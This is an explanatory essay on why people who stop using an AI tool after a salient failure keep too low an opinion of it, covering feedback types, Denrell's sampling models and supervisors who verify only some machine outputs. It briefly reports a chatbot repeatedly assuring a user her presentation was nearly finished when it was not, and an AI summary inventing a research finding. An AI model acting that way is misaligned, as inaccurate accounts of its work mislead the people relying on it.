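# How visible AI failures distort later reliance when people stop observing the system

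## Visible AI failures and what people can observe after them

People who see an AI system make an obvious mistake often use it less afterwards. Researchers in psychology, economics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have examined this reaction for decades, first with autopilots and factory controllers, and later with forecasting algorithms and chatbots. A person who uses a system less also sees less of how it performs, and so has less evidence for deciding whether to return to it.

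In an invented but ordinary example, an employee asks her company's AI tool to summarise a market report for a presentation. The summary gives the sector's growth as 31%. A colleague looks for the number in the report and cannot find it, because the tool made it up. The employee corrects the slide, stops using the tool and goes back to reading the reports herself. A year later, when someone asks her about the tool, she says it invents numbers. She is describing the tool as it was when she stopped using it, although her employer may have replaced the model behind it twice since then.

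*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an incident that resembles the first half of the employee's story. In April, Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarize a paper he had co-written. The summary said the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops that did not look at memory at all. Unlike the employee, Illingworth kept using AI tools, and he asks for the original source of every number he means to repeat. By November he found that the tools were much better in his own use and that invented references had "pretty much stopped". He could not have observed this if he had stopped using the tools in April. Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, has described something like the second half of the story. According to Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026),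 he remarked that many people let a single session with the free version of ChatGPT define their view of AI. This is one insider's impression, not a measurement, but it describes the employee well.

### Belief, use and evidence

The phrase "losing trust" conflates three changes that may have occurred: the employee may think less of the tool, use it less, or no longer see new evidence about it. Any of these can happen without the others. She might think less of the tool but keep using it because her manager insists, and so continue to see new evidence about it. She might stop using it without thinking any less of it, because she always assumed it sometimes made things up and the harm of showing a client a wrong number outweighs the tool's benefits. Or she might stop using it but still see its output every day in her colleagues' documents.

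Trust is a person's belief or expectation about how well a system will perform. Reliance is what the person does with the system, such as using it, following its advice or delegating to it. The distinction comes from research on industrial automation, particularly *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their model, reliance depends on trust but also on workload, the effort of engaging the system, perceived risk and confidence in one's own ability. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may not have time to switch it on.

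Not everyone follows this usage. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control. Experimenters seldom observe trust directly, so they infer it from what people do, such as accepting advice or handing over a decision. This is reasonable for experiments, but it obscures the difference between use and opinion, which matters for the employee. A drop in use alone is weak evidence that anyone's opinion has changed.

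Underreliance means using a system less than its performance warrants, and overreliance means using it more. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the older terms, disuse and misuse, to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology of how people use automation. Lee and See describe underreliance in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and so put the benefits at risk. Their example of overreliance is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

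"Warrants" in those definitions can apply to a whole system or to each of its outputs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, takes up a case-by-case standard, under which people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, somebody who accepts everything from a very accurate system is merely complying with it. The employee made a single decision about the whole tool. Lee and See would say that her trust had low functional specificity, meaning that she did not distinguish one function of the system from another. A tool that invents figures in summaries may still be good at reformatting tables, but she stopped using it for both.

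It is also unclear whether reliance should be judged by how the system performs or by what the person has reason to believe about it. Irlenbusch describes under-reliance as rejecting useful AI "despite credible evidence of performance". Suppose the employee's tool has improved and nobody has told her. She underrelies on it if the standard is its current performance, but not if the standard is the evidence she has. A fair part of the disagreement over whether people abandon AI too readily comes from this choice of standard. Defining under-reliance by performance has the advantage of not judging her reasoning, since a person can underrely on a system without having made any mistake.

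The employee reacted to a salient failure, an error that is easy to notice and remember regardless of how common it is. An invented percentage is salient because it is precise, checkable and embarrassing. An error's salience doesn't determine how harmful it is. Illingworth now mostly sees summaries that overclaim, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause, and a reader could base a decision on such an error without ever noticing it. Salience also doesn't indicate frequency. Someone who stops using a tool after the first invented figure can't tell whether it invents a figure in one of every five summaries or one of every five hundred.

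### Full, selective and absent feedback

To judge whether a system was right, a person needs to know both what it output and what turned out to be true. How often people learn both varies across everyday settings.

Under full feedback, the person learns the system's result in every case, whether or not they used the system. For example, people who see a weather forecast on a screen in an office lobby later find out whether it was right, even if they ignored it when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

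Selective feedback arrives only when the person uses the system or acts on its advice. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) uses the standard example of lending, in which a bank finds out whether a customer defaults only if it grants the loan. When a scoring system recommends an applicant and the loan officer refuses, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so nobody can check the recommendation. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, a theoretical paper on people who supervise machines, gives a medical example in which the supervisor can verify the machine's advice about a biopsy only by going ahead with one. The employee is in a worse position than either of them because she no longer sees any output to check, while the loan officer still reads the recommendations and lacks only some of the outcomes.

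When feedback is absent, people see the AI's output but never learn whether it was correct. Illingworth points out that if the paper had been somebody else's, he could not have known from the summary alone that the 27% was false. Experimenters can create the same situation on purpose. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes a prediction task in which one group saw the actual outcome after each prediction and another group never did, so the second group could not tell whether the AI's advice was helping or hurting them.

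Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) tested all three arrangements in an experiment on trust between strangers. Some participants found out whether the other person was trustworthy whatever they decided, some found out only if they chose to trust, and some never found out. The second condition is the closest match to an employee deciding whether to try a tool again.

The type of feedback determines how much control people have over the evidence they see. With full feedback, people who form a low opinion of a system after a failure still see its later results, whether or not they keep using it. With selective feedback, their choices determine which results they see, so if they stop using the system, their beliefs rest on the results they saw before then. Psychologists call this experience sampling. With no feedback, people don't learn how well the system performs even if they keep using it, so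 they have to judge it by something else, such as how fluent its output sounds.

Laboratory studies of people working with AI seldom recreate situations where people see the AI's results only if they keep using it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) coded the designs of the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI performance. Only 10 studies had any condition in which participants learned the correct answers. Those 10 supplied 98 of the 370 effects, and in 94 of the 98, participants received feedback on every trial. Participants also rarely chose whether to see the AI's output. In 350 of the 370 effects, the procedure showed it to them during the task or after they gave a first answer, and participants had to request it in only 8. The typical study lasted a single session.

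The counts cover studies of joint performance, not every experiment on how people react to machine error. Berger and colleagues recommend a wider search that would include older work on automation and on judgement. Still, the counts show that the common designs differ greatly from office conditions, since most participants saw no outcomes and nearly all the rest saw every one. An experiment with full feedback can measure how heavily people weigh an error when they also see the later successes, but it cannot measure what happens when, like the employee, they don't see them.

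### What the missing-feedback argument requires

After an AI system fails, people trust it less, so they use it less and have fewer chances to observe it. Without new observations, they have no reason to regain trust. Lee and See described the same feedback loop for industrial automation. The loop preserves a mistaken opinion only if people who stop using the system also stop getting evidence about it, and if using the system would reveal its errors.

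The kind of system determines whether people can still see how well it performs after they stop relying on it. Lee and See contrast automation that marks possible targets on a display with automation that controls a pump. An operator who ignores the target markers still sees them and can notice when they are right, but one who runs the pump by hand has no automatic control to watch. A chatbot is more like the pump controller, because it gives no answers to people who stop asking it questions.

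The employee could still learn from colleagues that the tool has improved, and Lee and See's model includes reputation and gossip among the things that shape trust. But colleagues' accounts may be a poor substitute for using the tool. A sound memo that a colleague wrote with AI looks like any other sound memo, while an invented figure is something people tell each other about. Axios describes one camp of doubters as people who still see AI as "glitchy chatbots and viral fails". If colleagues talk more about failures than successes, what people hear after they stop using the tool could harm its reputation more than hearing nothing would.

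It is less obvious why use must reveal errors, but the claim that low opinions outlast high ones depends on this condition. Someone who overrates a tool keeps using it, sees its mistakes and forms a fairer view, while someone who underrates it stops using it and stays wrong. If use does not reveal mistakes, the inflated opinion lasts too. Going back to the tool would not help the employee much either, because she cannot learn about it from fifty more summaries if she cannot tell a faithful one from a false one.

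How easily people can notice an AI's errors depends on the task. When a program won't run, the user sees the fault within seconds. Errors in a summary are visible only to readers who check the source, which Illingworth estimates takes about two minutes per figure, and many readers won't do it. People may also check less as a system improves. Lee and See note that operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Illingworth similarly complains that people stop looking for chatbots' mistakes when there are fewer to find.

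The employee's mistakenly low opinion of the tool could have arisen in two ways. She would say the same thing about the tool in either case, but correcting her opinion would take different evidence. She may have been unlucky and met in her first week a kind of error that the tool rarely made, in which case seeing a few dozen more summaries at the time would have corrected her opinion. Or she may have been right that week and the tool has changed since, in which case no amount of earlier observation would have helped and she needs to see fresh results. Her trust would then have poor temporal specificity, which is Lee and See's term for how quickly trust follows changes in a system's capability.

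### Four answers

On the missing-feedback view, she still avoids the tool because she no longer sees the results that would change her mind. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) is named for this lasting bias against whatever once disappointed, and gives the example of diners who avoid a restaurant after one poor meal and never learn whether it was just a bad night. On the harsh-judgement view, she would hold the invented figure against the tool even if she saw every later result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) imagine drivers who excuse their own wrong choice of route but lose confidence in a GPS that errs, a pattern called algorithm aversion when the algorithm is the better guide. A defender of sound withdrawal would reply that leaving made sense given what she knew, the harm a wrong figure could do her and how long checking takes. Those who think people mostly rely on AI too much would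 consider her an exception and worry instead about the colleague who pastes the 31% into a slide without checking it.

Someone who stops using an AI summarizer after seeing it fail may lack feedback on its later work, judge machines more harshly than people, or have good reason to stop. A scored record of all the tool's output over the past year would help distinguish these explanations. If she lacked feedback, a good record should bring her back. If she judges machines harshly, the record will persuade her less than the same record from a human assistant would. If she had good reason to stop, she will want to know whether the record covers her kind of task and whether she could catch the remaining errors. Overreliance becomes a concern if she returns, finds the next thirty summaries correct, and stops opening the original reports.

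## Why low opinions of a system outlast high ones

People who underrate a tool see fewer of its results than people who overrate it, so they have fewer chances to correct their opinion. Opinions of the tool therefore end up too low on average, even when every user remembers each result correctly and weighs it fairly.

This argument was first made about people and organizations, two decades before chatbots. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that anyone who learns by repeating what worked will drop some options that only looked bad at the start. This habit works against risky and new options in particular, and an AI tool that an office has just adopted is usually both. Risky options produce more bad starts, and new ones have no long record to offset them. Denrell and March used this to explain why people and organizations seem to avoid risk and resist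 change, which observers usually attribute to character or culture.

The name "hot stove effect" comes from a remark by Mark Twain, which *Information sampling, judgment and the environment* (Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues, 2019) quotes in full. Twain describes a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never does it again. He thinks this is wise, "but also she will never sit down on a cold one". The cat is right about the first lid, but she then avoids all the others and so never learns that some are cold.

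### Three tasks and a decision

In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, Denrell (2005) explained why bad first impressions of other people last longer than good ones. A first impression depends partly on luck, since anyone can have a bad day. A bad one makes the two people less likely to meet again, and only another meeting can change it. Denrell used this to explain why people think worse of members of other groups and better of those who are physically close to them. Neighbours keep meeting whether they like each other or not, so their bad first impressions can change.

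The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose it succeeds on 80% of the tasks people give it, and each user first tries it on three. Anyone who sees two or three failures leaves for good, while everyone else stays long enough to learn the true rate.

| Failures in three tasks | Share of users | Estimate after three tasks | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 100% | 80% |
| One | 38.4% | 67% | 80% |
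| Two | 9.6% | 33% | 33% |
| Three | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

After three tasks, users' estimates of the system's success rate average exactly 80%, which is the true rate. The 10.4% of users who then leave had estimated 31% on average, and they keep that estimate. Those who stay had estimated 86% on average, and further use brings them down to 80%. The mean estimate across all users therefore drops to about 75%.

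Every user in this example reads the evidence correctly. A user who saw two failures in three tasks and estimates a success rate of one in three has correctly calculated the rate she observed, and she would judge a human assistant with the same record the same way. With enough further tasks, her estimate would have reached 80%, like everyone else's.

No user holds the average estimate of 75%. Nine in ten know the true rate, and the tenth thinks the system is hopeless. A survey of current users would show no bias, while a survey of everyone who had ever tried the system would show mild pessimism on average. An analyst who looked only at that average could easily mistake it for slight wariness among people in general. To detect the hot stove effect, researchers have to find and survey the people who stopped using the system.

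### When people cut back instead of leaving

Assuming that people leave for good is a strong assumption, since many who think badly of a chatbot still open it now and then. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias persists without this assumption. He gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires a few from another when too few of its preferred candidates accept. The firm keeps learning about the second university, but more slowly.

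In his model a learner first observes *k* results and averages them. If the average is above a cutoff *c*, the learner goes on to observe *h* more results, where *h* stands for a high number. If it is at or below the cutoff, the learner observes only *l* more, a low number. The final belief is the plain average of everything observed. Results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and Denrell sets their true mean at zero, so any average belief other than zero is an error. Denrell's formula for the final belief, averaged over many learners, can be written as

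$$\text{mean belief} = -\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi k}}\left(\frac{k}{k+l}-\frac{k}{k+h}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{k\,c^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The minus sign means that beliefs end up too low whenever *h* is larger than *l*. The term before the brackets reflects how far luck pushes first impressions from the truth. It grows with σ, because noisier results make bad starts worse, and shrinks as *k* rises. The two fractions in the brackets are the first batch's share of all observed results, first for disappointed learners and then for satisfied ones. Their difference is how much more a bad start counts than a good one, so the bias is zero if *h* equals *l*. The last factor equals one when the cutoff is at the true mean and shrinks as the cutoff moves away in either direction. Very tolerant learners nearly always continue and very demanding ones nearly always cut back, so luck has little influence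 on how much either group goes on to see.

In Denrell's worked example, each learner starts with two trials, then takes ten more if their average result is above zero or one more if it is below. Results average zero over the long run, with a standard deviation of 1. After two trials, half the learners have a positive average, with a mean of 0.564, and the other half have a negative one, with a mean of −0.564. Those who started well end up with 12 trials, so the first two count for only a sixth of the total and the group's mean shrinks to 0.094. Those who started badly end up with only three trials, so the first two count for two-thirds and the group's mean is still −0.376. The two figures average −0.141, which is the mean belief the formula gives.

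In the same example, 58.7% of the final averages fall below the true value of zero. About 37% of the learners who started high end up below zero, while only about 20% of those who started low end up above it. With a standard deviation of 5, the mean belief falls to −0.705, exactly five times as far, but the share of averages below zero is almost the same, at 58.3%. The 0.4-point difference is presumably simulation error, since multiplying every result by five cannot change which averages are negative.

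The size of the bias depends a good deal on whether disappointed people stop entirely or come back once. If *l* is zero in Denrell's example, the mean belief is −0.235, so a single further trial removes two-fifths of the bias. Similarly, in the AI example, if each user who left the 80% system came back for one more task, their average estimate would rise from 31% to 43%. After ten more tasks it would be 69%.

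The normal distribution and the two fixed sample sizes only simplify the arithmetic. Denrell proves that the average belief is too low for any distribution of results, provided that a better start always leads to a larger second sample. The first batch makes up *k*/(*k* + *n*) of the final average, where *n* is the size of the second batch. The bias equals the covariance between the first batch's average and that weight, a measure of how the two vary together. The covariance is negative because a better start leads to a larger second sample and so carries less weight. If the results are also symmetric around a single peak, more than half of all learners finish below the truth. Denrell proves a similar downward bias in average beliefs for learners who give extra weight to their latest results.

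The theorem also applies in reverse. Managers who test a tool harder after a bad start, but approve it without further testing after a good one, will overrate their tools on average because they correct first impressions that were too low and keep those that were too high.

Statisticians have found the same bias in data that software collects, even when no person forms an impression. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, studied clinical trials and website tests that send more participants to whichever version is doing well. They proved that the average result for each version is too low if two conditions hold. A better record must never make a version less likely to be chosen, and the results of a version that is passed over must not affect which of the others is chosen. Their smallest example has three trials. Suppose an office tries two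 AI tools once each and gives the third task to whichever did better, with the first tool winning ties. If both tools succeed 80% of the time, their formulas put the first tool's average record 6.4 percentage points too low and the second's 1.6 points too low.

The negative bias applies to a tool chosen in advance and scored after a fixed number of trials. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the bias can turn positive if the results also determine when to stop testing or which option to report. A company that tries five AI tools, keeps the one with the best record and quotes that record is probably overstating the tool's performance. The hot stove effect therefore applies most directly to the tools a company drops.

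### Learners who allow for small samples

The learners in these examples give three results as much weight as they would give three hundred. A more careful person would know that two failures in three tasks prove little. The standard model of such a person is a Bayesian learner, who starts with a prior (a spread of expectations before seeing any results) and revises it only as far as the amount of evidence justifies.

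Denrell proves that Bayesian learners have no bias on average. The mean of their final beliefs equals the mean of the prior, however strongly their first impressions affect how much more they observe. This is because a learner who could predict that further results would raise her estimate should have raised it already.

In Denrell's simulation, most Bayesian learners ended with a belief below the prior mean of zero. The options they met varied in quality, and every learner knew that half were above zero and half below. Learners took two trials, then ten more if their belief was positive or one more if it was negative. When individual results varied about as much as the options themselves, 53.4% of learners ended with a negative belief about their option. When the variance of the results was five times that of the options, the share was 57.7%.

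The two findings are compatible because many mildly negative beliefs balance a smaller number of strongly positive ones. Learners who end up with a low opinion have seen little, so their view stays close to the prior and is only mildly negative. Those who end up with a high opinion have seen a lot and can be confident that their option is very good. In an office, most people would vaguely feel that the AI tool isn't much use, while a minority with long experience would be sure that it is.

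"No bias on average" here means an average over all the options a learner might have met, good and bad, so the users of one particular system can still misjudge it. Bayesian learners who meet an unusually good option underrate it at first, because their prior pulls their estimates toward what is typical. In the 80% example, if users began by considering every success rate equally likely, those who left would estimate the rate at 40% or 20% instead of 33% or zero. If the others still learned the true rate, the mean belief would be about 76%, hardly better than before. Good background knowledge helps much more. A user who already expected 80%, with as much confidence as ten earlier results would give her, would still put the rate at 69% after two failures in three, and might well stay.

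A learner who stops observing a system may have good reasons, but she then misses the results that would correct her low opinion of it. *The Hot Stove Effect* argues that even a rational algorithm can end up with this bias.

### When recent results count most

In Denrell's two-step model the bias disappears if everyone eventually gathers enough results. It can last indefinitely if people keep choosing and give their latest results a fixed weight. Le Mens and colleagues modelled a person who chooses repeatedly between two options. The better she thinks an option is, the more likely she is to choose it, but she never rules either out. After each result she moves her estimate part of the way toward what she just saw. In the long run her estimate of the first option averages

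$$E[\hat{Q}_1] = \mu_1 - \frac{s\,b}{2-b}\,\sigma^2\,\frac{e^{-s\mu_1}}{e^{-s\mu_1}+e^{\pi_1-\pi_2}\,e^{-s\mu_2}}$$

μ₁ and μ₂ are the true qualities of the two options, and σ² is the variance of their results. She gives the newest result a weight *b*, from zero to one, and *s* is how closely her choices follow her estimates. The two values of π stand for popularity, or anything else that leads her to an option regardless of what she thinks of it.

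With the researchers' simulation values (qualities of 2 and 2.5, a variance of 4, *b* at one-half, *s* at 1) and equal popularity, a decision-maker's estimates settle at about 1.17 and 2.00. She underrates both options, especially the worse one. She returns to each occasionally, but the bias never goes away because a new run of bad luck soon outweighs what she learned before and keeps her away again.

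This formula explains an odd finding of Denrell and March's, that slow, imprecise or forgetful learners suffer less from the hot stove effect. Giving the newest result a weight of one-tenth instead of one-half cuts the bias to about a sixth. Less consistent choices (a lower *s*) usually reduce it too. But Denrell and March note that such learners also stay longer with options that really are poor.

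Popularity matters because it brings people back to things they dislike. If the worse option in the example becomes popular enough that its π exceeds the better option's by 2, its estimate rises to about 1.76 and the better option's drops to about 1.41. The person in the example now prefers the worse option, though nobody has recommended it to her. Similarly, an employee in an office where everyone shares files through one AI tool has to keep using it, so an early bad impression may fade, but she may never go back to a better tool that disappointed her once.

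Extra contact raises average opinion only if it reaches people with low opinions. If it mainly brings back people who already like the option, it corrects their overestimates and the average can fall. Le Mens and colleagues checked which case applied to 455,903 members of a hotel chain's loyalty programme. Of these, 62,182 returned to the first hotel they had tried within 180 days. Having more reviews raised a hotel's chance of a return visit mainly among guests who had given it low scores. Satisfaction had a modest effect. At a hotel with no recent reviews, each extra point on a ten-point scale raised the odds of a return by about 5%. The researchers did not test whether a second stay improved a guest's opinion.

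### Whether people behave this way

Laboratory evidence supports the mechanism but also shows that other tendencies compete with it. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) gave 42 students in Kyoto two unmarked buttons and 400 chances to press one. One button always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points on 80% of presses and nothing on the rest, so it paid more on average. After each press, the students saw only the payoff from the button they had chosen.

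Participants chose the better button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Fujikawa attributes the result to two opposing effects. A zero puts people off the better button, as the hot stove effect predicts. But people also tend to judge from a few recent results. Most short runs contain few zeros or none, so the button looks better than it is. Similarly, in the 80% example, just over half the users see no failure in three tasks and briefly believe the system is perfect.

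The individual results look more like the AI example than the average does. Of the 42 students, 24 chose the better button more than half the time, while eight chose it in fewer than 5% of trials. Three of those eight pressed it once in 400 trials, and two never pressed it, so a bad result from it can't have put those two off. Some students may also have liked the certainty of the 3 points. Fujikawa did not run a version that showed students what the other button would have given them.

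*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) describes a game in which players learned which beans were good and which were bad by choosing whether to eat them. Players learned the bad beans better than the good ones, because they avoided some good beans they wrongly thought were bad. This asymmetry disappeared when players were told the value of every bean on every trial, whether or not they ate it. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment on trust between strangers is consistent with this result. But Fazio and colleagues also found that players generalized more strongly from bad beans than from good ones when judging beans they had never seen. Denrell's model cannot account for this, because it covers only one option at a time. A person who has given up on one chatbot and expects little from the next may be generalizing in the same way.

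### What the model assumes about AI users

This explanation assumes that bad results reduce use, but with AI they sometimes don't. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes a participant called Rhonda whose chatbot failed ten hours before a meeting, after assuring her several times that her presentation was nearly finished. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because it had earlier helped her with much bigger things, including leaving a religious cult. Her case is consistent with the explanation, since one failure should not outweigh a long good record. Another remark in the study is harder to reconcile with it: "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." People who expect errors and use a tool anyway continue to see evidence of how well it works, even if their opinion of it is low. However, the study's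 examples come from people who still use AI, so they give little indication of how many others left after a similar failure.

Users also have to recognize a failure when they see one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on whether people adjust their reliance to the quality of an advisor's arguments. When participants weren't already confident of the right answer, advisors were as persuasive about false claims as about true ones. The paper concludes that a system could repeatedly mislead people who neither know the subject nor find out the correct answers, and lose little influence over them.

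The most serious limit on this argument is that users may not notice every failure. In the example of a system that succeeds 80% of the time, if users notice only half the failures, only 2.8% of them leave and the rest come to believe it succeeds 90% of the time. The mean belief is then about 88%, well above the truth. The underestimates of those who leave and the overestimates of those who stay roughly cancel when users miss a fifth of the failures. If users miss more than that, average opinion ends up too high, even though the few who left still think far too badly of the system.

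Rare but severe failures can also keep people using a system they should leave. A tool might save an hour on 99% of tasks and lose 150 hours on the remaining 1%, so that its users lose about half an hour per task on average. In their first three tasks, 97% of users would see no failure, and just over half would still have seen none after 68. Most would therefore overrate the tool for a long time. Denrell's theorem about the average belief still holds here, but his result that most people underrate an option does not apply, because it requires symmetric outcomes and these are extremely lopsided.

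The three-task example also assumes that the system stays the same and that users hear nothing about it from others. But other people's reports might not correct a low opinion. Denrell points out that if buyers avoid products with poor reviews, and only buyers write reviews, bad reviews last longer than good ones. Similarly, a tool can keep a bad reputation in an office because nobody there is using it, so nobody can report better results.

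### When the bias fades

A longer initial trial period removes most of the effect. If users of the 80% system tried ten tasks instead of three, and left only if more than half failed, 0.6% would leave instead of 10.4%. In Denrell's formula, raising the number of initial trials from two to twenty, with everything else the same, shrinks the mean error from 0.141 to about 0.025.

A more reliable system also loses fewer people to bad luck. At a true success rate of 95%, only 0.7% of users would leave after seeing two or more failures in three tasks, and the mean belief would be about half a percentage point too low. At 60%, more than a third would leave and the mean belief would be under 49%. The bias grows if users are stricter. If people left the 80% system after a single failure in three tasks, almost half would leave and the mean belief would be about 70%.

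People can also correct the bias by deliberately returning to options they have neglected. Nie and colleagues compared two computer programs that chose repeatedly among three options. One always chose the option with the best average so far, and after early bad results from the best option, it sometimes settled on an inferior one. Its estimate of the best option stayed too low throughout the 500 rounds. The other program gave extra credit to options it had rarely tried, and its bias about the best option soon disappeared. Under both programs, though, the inferior options could stay underrated for a long time.

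*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates how slowly this kind of correction can work. It studies a standard program that also gives extra credit to neglected options. For every option except a single clear winner, the bias relative to ordinary sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the logarithm of the number of choices made, so going from 100 choices to 10,000 removes only 29% of this relative bias. The estimates still become accurate in absolute terms, because the sampling error itself shrinks, but they still tend to be too low. The relative bias is most troublesome when two options are equally good, as an AI tool and doing the work by hand might be for many tasks.

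Programs that explore more have less bias, but they also choose inferior options more often. An office worker faces the same tradeoff. If she believes a tool fails two times in three, she expects to redo six or seven of the next ten tasks she gives it.

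## Supervisors who see only some of a machine's results

A doctor whose hospital has installed a diagnostic system cannot stop using it the way an office worker can stop using a chatbot. She sees its recommendation for every patient and decides each time whether to follow it. This makes her an overseer, a person responsible for accepting, overruling or suspending an AI system's output. She usually learns whether the recommendation was right only if she orders a biopsy.

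In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, published online in 2023, the management scientists Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan ask whether such an overseer ever learns if the machine is a better judge than she is. In their model, this depends largely on how common the illness is. She may never reach a conclusion about a machine that is better than she is, and may wrongly become certain that a worse machine is better.

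A supervisor who sees only some of a machine's results has a gap in her evidence called verification bias. The term comes from research on medical tests, where work on the problem dates back to at least 1978. If only patients who test positive get a definitive check, the check reveals the test's false alarms but not the illnesses it missed.

### One patient at a time

The doctor examines the patient and judges whether the patient is ill. The machine also classifies the patient as ill or healthy. The doctor knows how often she is right, but she knows only that the machine is one of two types, "better" or "worse". Her belief *b* is the probability she assigns to its being the better type. When they disagreed, she would follow the machine if she were certain it was better, and her own judgement if she were certain it was worse.

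She works out the probability that the patient is ill from the two opinions, her belief about the machine, and the share of patients who are ill. She orders a biopsy if that probability reaches a fixed threshold. She never orders one just to test the machine, because the stakes are high and she wants the best decision for the patient.

After a biopsy she revises her belief by Bayes' rule. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *b*/(1 − *b*), because each result then adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

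$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} + \ln\frac{P(\text{machine's opinion}\mid\text{truth, better type})}{P(\text{machine's opinion}\mid\text{truth, worse type})}$$

Without a biopsy, her log-odds stay where they were.

Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor correctly diagnoses 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. The better machine correctly diagnoses 90% of each group, and the worse machine 70%. One patient in ten is ill, and the doctor orders a biopsy when the chance of illness is at least 10%. She then follows the machine if she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be the better one, and her own judgement if she thinks it is less than 50% likely.

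Each correct opinion she verifies adds ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, to her log-odds that she has the better machine, and each error subtracts ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, so one error cancels more than four correct opinions. This weighting is fair because an error is stronger evidence of which type she has. The worse machine is three times as likely as the better one to make an error, whereas the better machine is only 1.3 times as likely to be right.

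Suppose the machine is the better type and she starts out 60% confident that it is. She and the machine then disagree about five patients.

| Patient | Doctor's opinion | Machine's opinion | Decision | Truth | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ill | Healthy | No biopsy | Healthy, but she doesn't find out | 60% |
| 2 | Healthy | Ill | Biopsy | Healthy | 33% |
| 3 | Healthy | Ill | No biopsy | Ill, but she doesn't find out | 33% |
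| 4 | Ill | Healthy | Biopsy | Healthy | 39% |
| 5 | Ill | Healthy | Biopsy | Healthy | 45% |

The machine was right about four of the five patients, but her belief in it fell from 60% to 45%. The false alarm about the second patient led her to overrule a correct alarm about the third, who went home ill. If she had learned the truth about all five, her belief would be 58% and she would still be following the machine. One more result like the last would raise her belief to 52%, and she would start following it again.

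### Always ignoring the machine, or always obeying it

De Véricourt and Gurkan compare this overseer with two simpler ones. The first decides on her own judgement alone, but still checks the machine's assessment against every biopsy result. She always learns the machine's type eventually, however common the illness is. She gets results only for patients she suspected were ill, but among them she sees the machine's alarms and all-clears, both right and wrong.

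The other overseer never overrules the machine. She orders a biopsy whenever it raises an alarm and at no other time, so she never finds out whether its all-clears were right. If the machine is the better type, her log-odds change per patient by an average of

$$p\,\alpha_B\ln\frac{\alpha_B}{\alpha_W}+(1-p)(1-\beta_B)\ln\frac{1-\beta_B}{1-\beta_W}$$

Here *p* is the share of patients who are ill, α is the share of ill patients a machine flags, and β is the share of healthy patients it clears. The subscripts mark the better and the worse type. In the example, the first term is positive because true alarms are evidence that the machine is the better type, and the second is negative because false alarms are evidence that it is the worse type. When illness is rare, the second term outweighs the first. With the invented figures, the two terms balance when 33% of patients are ill. Below that share,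 an overseer who always follows a machine of the better type becomes certain that it is the worse type.

Of every 100 patients in the example, the better machine correctly flags nine, falsely flags nine, and correctly clears 81. Those 81 all-clears are the best evidence of its accuracy, but supervisors never see them confirmed because nobody biopsies the patients it clears.

The opposite mistake happens when most cases deserve a yes. The average change for the worse machine has the same form, but is weighted by that machine's own rates of true and false alarms, and it turns positive when *p* exceeds 65%. Suppose 90% of a bank's applicants would repay a loan, and the bank lends when the chance of repayment is at least 90%. Suppose also that the loan officer and the two types of scoring system are as accurate as the doctor and her machines. Even with the worse system, about 95% of recommended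 applicants repay, so the system looks good. Its usual mistake is to reject people who would have repaid. This happens to 27 out of every 100 applicants, and the bank never finds out that they would have repaid.

### What happens when she can overrule it

The overseer in the full model switches between these two ways of working. She follows the machine when her belief is high and her own judgment when it is low. With other figures, there can also be a middle range in which she acts either only when both opinions are positive or whenever at least one is. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that her long-run belief depends on *p* as follows. The percentages come from the example.

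| Share of cases that call for action | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | She never settles | She learns that it is worse |
| Between 33% and 65% | She learns that it is better | She learns that it is worse |
| Above 65% | She learns that it is better | She may become certain of either |

The top row shows the doctor with the better machine. While she follows it, her log-odds fall by an average of 0.076 per patient, because she sees its false alarms but not its correct all-clears. While she overrules it, they rise by an average of 0.030 per patient, because her own biopsies show her that some of its all-clears were correct. She therefore alternates between following and overruling the machine forever. She takes between 23 and 31 patients on average to climb from 33% back to 50%, and during that time she makes twice as many mistakes as the machine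 would.

A doctor who sometimes follows a system and sometimes overrules it may only be unsure whether she or the system is better. Someone watching her might conclude that she knows which cases the system handles badly. De Véricourt and Gurkan offer their model as a new explanation for why people and machines seem to complement each other.

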